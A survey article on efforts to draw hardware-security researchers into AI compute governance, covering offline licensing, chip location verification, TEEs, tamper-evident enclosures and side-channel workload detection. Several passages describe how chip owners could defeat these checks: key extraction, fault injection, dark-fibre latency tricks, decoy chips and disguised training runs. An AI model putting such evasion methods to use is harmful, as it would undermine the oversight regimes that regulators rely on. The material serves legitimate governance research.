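# Efforts to recruit hardware-security researchers into AI governance

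## Why AI governance needs hardware-security researchers

AI governance covers the laws, international agreements and company rules that limit how people build and use AI systems. Hardware security is the study of how to attack and defend chips, boards and devices, including when the attacker holds the device. Since 2023, think tanks, research agendas, workshop organisers and philanthropic funders have called on hardware-security researchers to work on AI governance, mainly by helping to design chips and enclosures that could show an outsider how their owner uses them. This work is part of technical AI governance, which is technical research meant to make AI rules, audits or agreements workable.

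### Why rules might attach to chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing hardware. Chips are harder to copy, and harder to move across borders undetected, than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison and notes that a few companies dominate the chip supply, with Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication and ASML in manufacturing equipment. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect very few other users of electronics.

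The EU AI Act already places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). But regulators have to rely on the developer's own figure. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check a reported figure.

Knowing where AI chips are and who owns them would help inspectors, but it would not show what the chips are computing. Ownership is also only partly known. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

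Governing AI through chips may also become less effective. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to become intractable as violations require less computing power. Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, simulated training runs spread over many small sites. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a developer could pass 10^26 operations with under $4 billion of hardware, in clusters too small to trigger monitoring. Checks inside the chip would not find an undeclared site, so they can complement tracking but not replace it.

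### A chip that reports on its owner

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) verifies or enforces a rule about how people use AI chips. It is built into the chips, their firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs a device) or nearby equipment. O'Gara and colleagues discuss four kinds. Two produce verifiable reports, one on training and use and the other on which chips form a cluster. The third, location verification, usually times a chip's signed replies to servers at known places. The fourth, offline licensing, lets a chip run at full performance only while it holds a valid signed licence. Some versions need new chips, but others might need only a firmware update.

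Suppose two rival states agree not to train any model with more than a set number of operations. State A keeps its chips in its own guarded building, and State B wants to know how many operations one of those chips performed last month. The chip has to count its operations and send B a number that B can believe, even though A's engineers can do whatever they like to the chip.

The first issue is key storage. The chip signs its report with a private key, and B checks the signature with the matching public key. If A's engineers can read the private key, they can sign a report with any number they choose. O'Gara and colleagues therefore prefer chips that generate the key pair themselves and never release the private key.

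A might leave the key alone and replace the firmware that does the counting. Secure boot defends against this by having the chip check its firmware's signature when the power comes on. If the check fails, the chip does not start. The counting must also run somewhere A's operating system cannot reach, such as a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside. The counter also needs protection, because users can reset the performance counters on today's AI chips, and a well-timed power cut could stop a counter from saving its latest value.

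B receives the result through remote attestation, in which a device sends a signed statement that lets a distant party check what hardware and software the device is running. Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is free of bugs, so somebody also has to examine the code.

All of this fails if A can open the package and rewire it. Tamper-evident hardware shows an inspector that someone interfered with it, while tamper-responsive hardware reacts to the interference, for example by erasing its keys. In 2018, Vincent Immler and colleagues presented a research design that wraps a device in an envelope and derives the cryptographic key from tiny manufacturing variations in the envelope. Drilling a hole changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive the correct key and the data inside stays encrypted. This protects the data even if the attack happens while the power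 is off, when an alarm circuit would need a battery to work.

A chip's power draw and electromagnetic emissions vary with the data it handles, so an attacker who records enough of them can sometimes work out its cryptographic key without opening the chip. Side-channel analysis is the study of such leaks and how to suppress them. In a related technique called fault injection, an attacker briefly disturbs the chip's supply voltage or fires a laser at it so that it skips a security check.

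### Why a phone or a smart card is easier

In the treaty case, the chip's owner is the attacker and can use a state's laboratories, whereas a phone's owner normally wants its security to work because the likely attacker is a thief or a snoop. Designers of bank cards also plan for a hostile holder, and their experience is useful here, but a bank card is small and uses little power. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts and combines several pieces of silicon in one package, so its enclosure has to release heat while keeping probes out. O'Gara and colleagues point out that false alarms are also a bigger problem for AI chips, because an error rate that hardly matters for one device can interrupt training in a cluster of thousands.

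Commercial TEEs have not solved most of this, because they were designed for a different customer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's version treats the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run its customers' virtual machines, as hostile. The same threat model assumes that whoever physically hosts the machine will not probe the memory bus, glitch the voltage or open the chip. That is a reasonable assumption for a cloud customer. When it fails, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a malicious operator can produce a valid attestation while running the work on a machine it physically controls.

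Research on securing AI models also often excludes physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026) presents a way to attest properties of large generative models on Intel processors and Nvidia H100 chips, but excludes physical attacks, including swapping one GPU (the usual kind of AI chip) for another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the trend behind such choices, which is towards trusted execution environments (TEEs) with very low overhead, even if they are less resistant to physical attacks.

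B would also have to trust the manufacturer, and it has little reason to if the chip comes from A's own industry. Asad and colleagues write that users of AMD's trusted execution environment (TEE) must trust the company's factories, key management and firmware, among other things. They also note that researchers extracted the root attestation secret from first-generation parts, which made it possible to forge attestation reports.

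Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) think it is so difficult to establish a chip both sides trust that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a scheme without one. Taps on every wire in and out of a data centre would compute hashes, short fingerprints of the traffic, and an inspector could later demand the data behind any hash. Passive optical splitters would let the data centre's owner confirm that only hashes reach the inspector. The scheme still requires physical monitoring of the whole site, since one untapped cable would defeat it, and engineers who know how people hide messages in packet timing and header fields. A treaty that used this scheme would therefore still need hardware specialists, though different ones.

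### The hardware-security community and its venues

People with these skills work in universities, chip companies and security firms, and they publish through a fairly small set of refereed venues. The conference on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems (CHES) dates from 1999 and belongs to the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). Its accepted papers have all appeared in a journal, TCHES, since 2018, according to IACR's *FAQ*. Under IACR's *CHES 2026* call for papers, at least three board members review each submission double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. The IEEE symposium on Hardware Oriented Security and Trust (HOST) is also double-blind and holds its 20th edition in May 2027. General security conferences such as USENIX Security also take hardware papers.

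Hardware-security researchers could submit work relevant to AI governance to CHES or HOST, although neither call names it as a topic. CHES invites work on tamper resistance and TEEs, and HOST on secure boot, attestation and hardware meters. Both leave their lists open, so either could consider a paper on a tested enclosure for an AI chip, even if it didn't discuss governance. Building and attacking the hardware takes far longer than review. For its first 2026 issue, TCHES set 15 July 2025 as the submission date and 15 September for decisions. There is also some overlap in people, since Stjepan Picek, on the CHES 2026 committee, and Aydin Aysu, a programme chair of HOST 2027, both co-wrote the paper by O'Gara and colleagues.

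Technical AI governance has no consistent, dedicated venue. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei give this as a reason for holding their workshop, which took place in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

### A scale for comparing outputs

A recruitment effort can lead to anything from a policy brief to a working device. The scale below runs from general analysis to hardware evidence that specialists have reviewed.

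| Step | What the work contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy report | Analysis of options for governments or companies, with no new hardware design | The taxonomy by Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Agenda paper | A list of problems for others to solve, with no new design or experiment | O'Gara and colleagues |
| Paper design | A specified mechanism that nobody has yet built | The network taps of Cankaya and colleagues |
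| Prototype or measurement in a preprint | A device, test or data set that has not passed review at a hardware or security venue | Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which detects AI training from a GPU's power and memory use |
| Peer-reviewed hardware work | A design, prototype, measurement or security test in a paper that a refereed security, cryptography or computer-architecture venue accepted | Immler's envelope, at HOST in 2018 |

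The scale measures whether an effort got hardware specialists to do hardware research, not the effort's merit. A refereed paper may rank above a policy report even if the paper goes unread and the report changes a law.

Workshop papers need sorting by what they contain and who reviewed them. HASP, a hardware-security workshop held with the computer-architecture conference MICRO, reviews submissions double-blind. It publishes accepted research papers in the ACM Digital Library, according to SIGARCH's *Call for Papers*. A HASP research paper that presents a design or a measurement therefore counts as peer-reviewed hardware work. A HASP position paper that only defines a problem is an agenda paper. A work-in-progress talk, which HASP leaves out of its proceedings, ranks no higher than a preprint.

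The ICML governance workshop is not a security, cryptography or architecture venue, so this report places its papers on one of the first four steps according to their content. MIRI had six papers there in 2026, ranging from an argument about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI to the classifier in the table. The paper by Cankaya and colleagues carries the footer of the main ICML proceedings, but MIRI lists it among the six workshop papers, so this report still classes it as a paper design.

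### Ansari's diagnosis

Ansari, who works in a school of computing and engineering, gives the most direct statement of why governance lacks hardware expertise. Ansari collected 20 mechanisms from the governance literature and rated each on four levels adapted from technology readiness levels (TRL), which run from 1 (basic idea) to 9 (proven in use). The levels are "currently deployable" (TRL 7–9), "near-term" (4–6), "requires R&D" (2–3) and "speculative" (1). Ansari then assessed how well each mechanism would serve domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a multilateral treaty or industry self-regulation.

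Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. Ansari rates four of them "requires R&D": on-chip counting of operations, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, hardware off-switches, and FlexHEG, a proposed design that seals an AI chip and a rule-checking processor in a secure enclosure. Domestic regulators are better placed, because cloud companies already hold billing records and can cut off customers. Drawing on an earlier think-tank estimate, Ansari allows 18 months to four years for development and another four years for chips with the new features to spread.

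The mismatch is real but only partial. Ansari also rates physical inspection and coarse monitoring of electricity use as strong fits for a treaty, and both could start now. A state laboratory could probably defeat a single chip, but editing thousands one by one would be implausibly expensive. Ansari therefore proposes a standard of tamper evidence, modeled on nuclear inspections, rather than a chip that no state could ever break into. The larger worry is that a state could insert a backdoor during design or manufacture, which would then spread through a whole production run.

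The ratings are one person's reading of published work, as Ansari acknowledges, and parts of it become outdated quickly. Ansari marks TEEs down because confidential computing on GPUs did not yet cover several chips at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between GPUs and attests the whole setup. That removes one obstacle but does not reduce the threat from a hostile owner.

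*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption, not technical feasibility, is the main limit on hardware governance. Ansari similarly concedes that the main objection to remote disablement is political. If adoption is the main limit, recruiting more engineers will not by itself produce a treaty. But a government can hardly judge whether to accept a mechanism without knowing how much an attack on it would cost, and finding that out is hardware-security work.

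Ansari also claims that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists write nearly all of the governance literature on hardware mechanisms, and that engineers who study hardware security rarely engage with governance. Ansari gives no count of authors or papers. The paper by O'Gara and colleagues has ten authors, at least six of whom are academic hardware-security researchers. That is some evidence against the claim, although the paper is an agenda. The recruitment efforts since 2023 allow a better test, because one can check who answered each call and how far up the scale the resulting work got. If engineers signed agendas and then returned to their usual subjects, Ansari is broadly right. A series of refereed hardware papers from these efforts would count against the claim.

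## Think-tank reports and the RAND expert workshop, 2023–2024

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) was the earliest of these calls. It proposed a way for governments to check whether anyone had trained a large neural network in breach of agreed rules. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep enough records to prove to an inspector how the training run had produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. Shavit, then at Harvard University, broke the scheme into narrow, unsolved technical problems that other researchers could take up. A related paper by Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud followed in July 2023, with tools for verifying what data a model was trained on, but it was machine-learning research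 and hardware specialists had no particular part in it.

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald addressed a more immediate problem, the smuggling of American AI chips into China despite US export controls. Fist was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), both think tanks. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, which CNAS published in October 2023, they proposed a registry of chip owners and random checks, a plan that needed inspectors more than engineers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes one version of these checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the export controls, would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate.

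However, inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald suggest backing up the serial-number check by having a powered-on chip identify itself cryptographically, which works only if the chip's key stays secret.

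### The January 2024 reports

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne of IAPS with Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed building a hardened security module into every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from running unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date and it held a current operating licence where rules required one. Much of the technology already exists. Apple uses it to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses it to check chips in its own data centres. But CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden it against a well-resourced attacker with physical possession of the chip. Ansari later used the same range.

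Most of the recommendations were for the US government. CNAS wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to lead a working group, with a technical panel from industry and academia. It wanted the Commerce Department to reward chip firms with promises about future access to export markets. The recommendation most relevant to academic laboratories was that NIST and public funders pay for research that could be done outside the chip firms, such as work on tamper-proof enclosures for high-end chips. CNAS also suggested a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of existing AI chips.

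These were good projects for hardware-security researchers, but CNAS was asking others to fund them. A professor reading the report in January 2024 would have found a research topic, but no grant to apply for and no chip company to work with.

In the same month, RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. Its subtitle refers to developing technical solutions that would exempt chips from two export-control categories. BIS had asked for proposals of this kind. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) described the CNAS and RAND reports as broad overviews that did not go into the details of a specific design.

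In April 2024 RAND held a virtual workshop at which 13 experts discussed four options for hardware mechanisms. Such workshops are an easy way for policy researchers to find out which ideas engineers consider hopeless. But participants could not test chips remotely, so the proceedings are expert opinion about designs and belong with the policy reports on the scale above, regardless of how many participants ran hardware laboratories.

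### Three classes of adversary

How secure a mechanism has to be depends on who is trying to defeat it. CNAS sorted these adversaries, who can include otherwise respectable companies, by how much they would spend and how much they would mind being caught.

| Class | Spending on attacks | Attitude to being caught | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Little | Very averse | A US technology company under domestic rules |
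| Covertly adversarial | Substantial | Prefers to avoid it | An international shell company |
| Openly adversarial | Very large | Indifferent | A rogue state or its intelligence agency |

State A in the earlier treaty example would be covertly adversarial while it wanted the treaty to survive, and openly adversarial once it no longer cared. A tamper-evident seal with occasional inspections can deter a covert adversary, who worries about what the inspector will find, but it does very little against a state that has already decided to leave. In that case, the chip has to resist the attack by itself.

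### How offline licensing would work

Both January reports proposed offline licensing. Petrie then tried to specify the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, including to chips it had already sold.

The licence is a small file. It names one chip, carries a licence number and grants a certain number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. A regulator signs it with a private key. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in about six days. The chip then works through four steps:

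1. After secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence and tests it. The licence must name this chip, its number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before, its allowance must be a sensible figure, and its signature must match the regulator's public key.
2. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If one passes, the chip records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
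4. The meter counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

The chip doesn't need a network connection for any of this, because the owner can load the file by hand. As an alternative to halting an offending chip, Kulp and colleagues suggested slowing its links to other chips, which would do more harm to a large training run than to somebody using a single chip. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, quotes Fist on wider uses, such as protocols that would let a developer deploy a model only after it had passed a safety evaluation.

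The third step is harder than it looks, because the chip has to keep a record of the licences it has used while its owner tries to erase it. An owner can easily rewrite ordinary flash memory. One-time fuses are much safer, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare. If each licence uses one bit, 100 spare bits over five years allow one licence every 18 days. Restarts use more bits, because the chip loses its remaining balance when the power goes off and needs a new licence. Longer licences would save bits, but a regulator would have to wait longer to stop the chip. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to generate a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it, which removes the need for a record but adds a round of communication.

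Petrie lists other possible attacks. An owner could tamper with the wires that feed the meter or find a workload that avoids the usage checks. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could write valid licences for any chip, so Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign. Most of the defences depend on details that chip firms don't publish. Petrie's estimate of three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version therefore relies heavily on Nvidia's brief public description of its H100 chip. That description mentions secure boot and protection against reinstalling old firmware, but Petrie could not tell how much secure memory was free.

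Petrie asked for independent researchers to attack the design and for a bug bounty, possibly run by chip firms or DARPA, the US defence research agency. Nvidia has not supported the general idea. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the company has said that its chips contain no kill switches and that adding them would be a mistake.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, then designed a version for new chips. Thousands of small circuits would each generate a random number, check a signed licence for that number, and control an essential function of the chip, such as data routing. An attacker would have to bypass most of these circuits without breaking the chip. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100. The main version stores no secret and keeps no record of past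 licences, which avoids the fuse problem. The design is a more convincing defence against physical attack than the firmware version, but no circuit has been fabricated, so it has not been tested against attacks on real hardware.

Policy reports discussed offline licensing before Petrie's 2024 paper sketched an engineering design for it. Although nobody had tested the idea on a chip, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cited Petrie's paper in its plan for a "pause button" on AI development.

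### Turning a reply time into a distance

In April 2024, IAPS published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, in which Asher Brass and Aarne argued for verifying where chips are located. They ruled out relying on GPS because data-centre walls block the signal and researchers had shown that about $200 of equipment could fake it. They preferred to time a chip's replies to trusted servers, which they called landmarks.

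Suppose a Japanese company says that its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The landmark sends a fresh challenge, the chip signs it, and the reply arrives 9.33 milliseconds after the challenge was sent. Half of that, 4.665 milliseconds, is the one-way time. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 4.665 × 200 = 933 kilometres from Osaka. A circle of that radius does not reach China. If the chip were in Shanghai, the one-way time would be about 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres, so a regulator could not rule out China and would have a reason to investigate.

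The test can show that a chip is near but not that it is far away, because a slow reply may just mean that the data took an indirect route. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is around nine times as far from Seoul. By the formula, 356 milliseconds allows a distance of 35,600 kilometres, which is farther than any two places on Earth are from each other.

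A regulator can set a maximum reply time and treat anything slower as unverified, which limits what a cheat gains by adding delay. Shortening the delay is the more serious attack. A company can lease dark fibre (unused optical cable) to avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimated that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 kilometres apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Dark fibre cannot exceed the 200-kilometre limit in the formula, but it can mislead methods that regulators calibrate on ordinary traffic. Radio or laser links might exceed the limit. A regulator could guard against them by using the speed of light in a vacuum, but the Tokyo chip's circle would then grow to about 1,400 kilometres and include Shanghai.

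IAPS accepted that sophisticated adversaries could sometimes get around the scheme. It compared the scheme to an email spam filter, which is worth having even though it misses some spam. That is a fair argument for catching smugglers, but a weaker one for a treaty, where a state might need to hide only one cluster.

This approach locates whatever device holds the cryptographic key. If an engineer extracts the key from a chip, a decoy in Tokyo can answer while the real chip runs in Shanghai. IAPS described the cryptographic part only broadly and left the detailed design to future research, so it did least to solve the problem closest to hardware security. The report offered no money, chips or industrial partner for that work. Its acknowledgements also suggest that a small circle of people was writing these reports. Brass and Aarne thanked nine people for discussion and input, and five of them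 (Fist, Grunewald, Kulp, Petrie and RAND's Lennart Heim) wrote or co-wrote other reports described here.

The cost estimates have also risen. In 2024 IAPS estimated that the whole scheme, using a few dozen landmarks, would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. That is still small compared with a chip firm's profits.

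### Academics, prototypes and measurements

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024), by Fist, Vivek Chilukuri and the IAPS fellow Tao Burga, called for research funding through DARPA, NIST and two federal semiconductor programmes. It also proposed export licences with conditions tied to hardware safeguards. As before, the proposed funding would come from the government. Private funders, including Longview Philanthropy in 2025, later offered money for prototypes.

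The think tanks also began to recruit more openly. In 2025, CNAS and RAND helped the non-profit FAR.AI organise *Technical Innovations for AI Policy*, a Washington conference meant to inspire and connect technical professionals. The programme included hardware-enabled mechanisms.

Seven professors did respond to the location work, giving interviews for an unsigned document that builds on the IAPS report and is also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*. They did not write it and do not necessarily endorse it. At least four of them, Ari Juels, AbdelRahman Abdou, Katharina Kohls and Zachary Weinberg, have co-written research on locating computers or files over a network. Their advice shows in the detail of the proposed method. Landmarks would first time one another to learn how delay relates to distance in each region. They would then ping the chip about 20 times and keep the fastest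 reply, which is the one least delayed by congestion. These professors are the right specialists for the timing problem, but protecting the key inside the chip requires a different specialty.

Engineers have since demonstrated the basic method on H100 chips, using ordinary rented Google Cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer. Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, and TechInformed reports that the company plans to enable it first on its Blackwell chips. No other idea from these reports has come as close to becoming a product, although pressure from Washington over chip smuggling explains Nvidia's work at least as well as the IAPS report does.

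The clearest example of follow-up research is *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026). To remove the risk of key extraction, it replaces the key with the chip's own physical quirks. Processors within a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which they finish, so the sequence serves as a fingerprint. Each challenge contains a new random seed that changes the race, so an owner cannot replay an old answer. Tee and Happel ran the test 480 times on 24 rented Nvidia H200s. One run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

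Timing is a serious difficulty for this method because the location check depends on milliseconds, while each fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute. An owner who computed the fingerprint just 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of up to 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel acknowledge that overclocking or better code could provide such a speedup, and that they have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable across temperatures and over a chip's lifetime. The experiment is still a clear advance on a policy report, though as an ICML governance workshop paper it counts as a measurement in a preprint. Tee did the work on a Pivotal Research fellowship and Happel is at the company TamperSec, so it did not come from a university hardware group.

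*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), also a preprint, reports a more precise location result. Its method uses 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network for measuring the internet, to place a server with Nvidia B200 chips within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and reject all 11 decoy sites. The method needs no key from the manufacturer. The paper addresses the same problem as the IAPS report but is not necessarily a response to it.

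The January 2024 reports have had a more diffuse influence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the network-tap proposal by Cankaya and colleagues, cites the CNAS report as an example of the on-chip approach. O'Gara and colleagues, whose agenda came out of an August 2024 workshop with hardware-security academics, cite the RAND paper as a sign of growing interest. Aarne and Petrie went on to propose FlexHEG in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024), with two co-authors from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Much of the follow-up came from people who were already writing about AI governance.

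### Were hardware papers the point?

Someone at CNAS or IAPS could reasonably reply that none of this is a failure, because both groups wrote their reports to inform policy. CNAS addressed its recommendations to US policymakers and expected chip firms to do most of the research, and firms often have little reason to publish what they build. If Nvidia ships location software, it will matter more to export enforcement than a paper at CHES would.

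By that standard, location verification has done well. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to explore it. The Chip Security Act, which would require it on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The think tanks' influence on these steps is hard to judge, but they had worked out a method and roughly estimated its cost before Congress took up the bill.

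The reply is less persuasive for offline licensing and for treaties. CNAS itself wrote that existing technologies need hardening before anyone relies on them against determined adversaries, and it wanted outside experts to attack them first. Industry groups have also objected to the Chip Security Act on technical grounds, asking for a full review of feasibility and standards before Congress legislates. Such a review would require estimates of what it costs to extract a chip's key or bypass its meter. The reports could not supply those estimates, and tests of later prototypes have mostly measured whether location checks work when nobody is attacking the chip.

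## "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" and later research agendas

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, July 2024) is aimed at technical researchers and the people who fund them, whereas the think tanks wrote mainly for governments and chip firms. It catalogues unsolved technical problems across AI governance, of which chips are only one part.

"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" sorts problems by the capacity, or ability, they call for and the target it applies to. The six capacities are assessment, access, verification, security, operationalization (turning laws and principles into technical procedures) and ecosystem monitoring. The first four each apply to four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Checking where a chip is, for instance, falls under verification of compute. Each entry explains why a problem matters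 and what remains unsolved, and the paper also lists more than 80 example research questions.

Anka Reuel of Stanford and Ben Bucknall of Oxford led a group of 33 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies such as Hugging Face. Three of them, Fist, Aarne and Heim, had already written or co-written think-tank reports on hardware mechanisms. None of the 33 listed a chip manufacturer or a hardware-security laboratory as an affiliation. The group later published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, in April 2025. It is still an agenda paper on the scale above, although it passed the journal's review.

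### The problems for hardware specialists

A guide at the front tells readers which problems suit their background. It sends hardware engineers to 11 areas, but has no entry for hardware security, so a specialist in side channels would have to combine the lists for hardware engineering, cybersecurity and cryptography. Only the hardware engineers' list includes tamper protection. The areas closest to hardware security are these:

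| Area | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|
| Chip location | Chip identities that are hard to fake, and ways to show that many chips are in one data centre |
| Workload verification | Proving which program and model a chip ran, while protecting private data and keeping large clusters fast |
| TEEs on AI chips | Whether they do what governance needs, and whether they withstand attack |
| Anti-tamper hardware | Enclosures that detect interference but leave room for cooling and fast links between chips |
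| Usage restrictions | Attesting which chips form a cluster, and limiting how owners connect them |

Some entries include a sketch of a solution. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a buyer still has 1,000 chips in one building or has resold most of them. The regulator could set a computing puzzle that only a large group of chips in the same place could solve by a deadline. A correct answer on time would be evidence that the chips were still together.

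Reuel and colleagues do not claim that any of this is feasible or take a position on whether it is desirable. They warn that hardware for monitoring large AI developers could also be used to spy on people using chips legitimately. They therefore include, as an example research question, how to design TEEs and their applications to limit such misuse.

### Two doubts about TEEs

Section 6.2.1 of the agenda covers TEEs on AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in training and running models. The first doubt is whether these TEEs would be useful for governance. TEEs were common on ordinary processors by 2024 but rare on accelerators, where the main example was Nvidia's H100. Cloud customers mostly want a TEE to keep data private, but a regulator also needs to know which chip produced a report and what data that chip was processing. Reuel and colleagues were unsure that existing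 TEEs could reliably attest to either.

Existing versions also mostly didn't cover several accelerators working together, which is a serious gap for rules on training. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, an accurate report from one chip covers a tiny share of the computation and doesn't identify the other 9,999. Reuel and colleagues suggested that researchers find out how much current and forthcoming chips could do, or specify the hardware, firmware and software that a whole cluster or data centre would need.

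The second doubt is about security. TEEs on accelerators were so new that independent researchers had done little to test them, so outsiders didn't know how well they worked in practice. There was some reason for suspicion, because earlier independent tests of TEEs on ordinary processors had found numerous potential vulnerabilities. Reuel and colleagues wanted similar work on GPUs, including the features their TEEs depend on, such as Nvidia's GPU system processor.

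They gave only novelty as the reason for the lack of testing, but secrecy probably contributed too. Tee and Happel, who later built the GPU fingerprint described above, had to develop it by trial and error because the workings of GPUs are proprietary. They wrote that inside knowledge would greatly help anyone testing the fingerprint's security.

Researchers outside the recruitment efforts have since tested GPU TEEs, but the doubt about their usefulness remains. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May 2026 meeting, found confidential computing typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A month later, Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, still considered it unclear whether governance could accept the security assumptions behind TEEs.

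### From a question to an experiment

One of the agenda's example questions is "How secure are existing implementations of TEEs on AI accelerators?" A hardware researcher would still have had to settle a lot before starting to answer it.

The threat model comes first, meaning who is attacking and what they can do. The attacker might be another customer on the same machine, a cloud operator who controls the software, or an owner with a laboratory and permission to destroy a few chips. A TEE that is secure against the first could be useless against the last. The agenda mentions well-resourced adversaries in its section on tampering, but its question about TEEs doesn't specify an attacker.

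Software attacks might be possible on a rented GPU, but cloud companies are unlikely to let customers solder wires to one. A physical attack therefore requires a chip that the researcher can open, and preferably a spare.

"Secure" also needs a measurable definition. One possible test is whether a team can extract the attestation key from an H100 in 30 days with $100,000 of equipment. Success would give a regulator an upper limit on the cost of an attack, but failure would be harder to interpret, since a better team might succeed. Finally, the work needs funding. Reuel and colleagues hoped that funders would read their paper, but it offered no grants itself.

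The catalogue omits most of what makes a question practical for a laboratory, though it would be unfair to expect 80 experimental protocols from one this broad. A later experiment shows what it takes to supply the missing parts.

### An experiment with the gaps filled in

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) addresses another problem on the agenda, how to tell what kind of job a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp wanted to distinguish AI training from inference (running an already trained model) and from computing unrelated to AI.

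In their threat model, the operator controls the GPU and all its software, and can rewrite the training program to disguise it. The verifier sees only the current flowing through the GPU's auxiliary power cables. Amodo Design, which offers GPUs fitted with measuring instruments for security research, provided one Nvidia H200. The main measure of success was how often a classifier detected training. Pivotal Research supported both this project and Tee's work.

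The probe was a Rogowski coil, a loop that clamps around a cable and senses changes in the current. It took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 ordinary runs, covering 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and trained a classifier to decide first whether a job was AI and then whether it was training. On models not included in its training data, it sorted jobs into the three groups with 97% accuracy. Training is recognizable mainly by a brief drop in power draw when the GPU updates the model's weights, probably because memory speed limits that step.

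They then recorded 680 runs with the training disguised in four ways, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the runs for three of the four disguises. The other disguise mixed a lot of decoy inference with a few small training updates that changed only an add-on to the model, and the classifier caught 48% to 88% of those runs.

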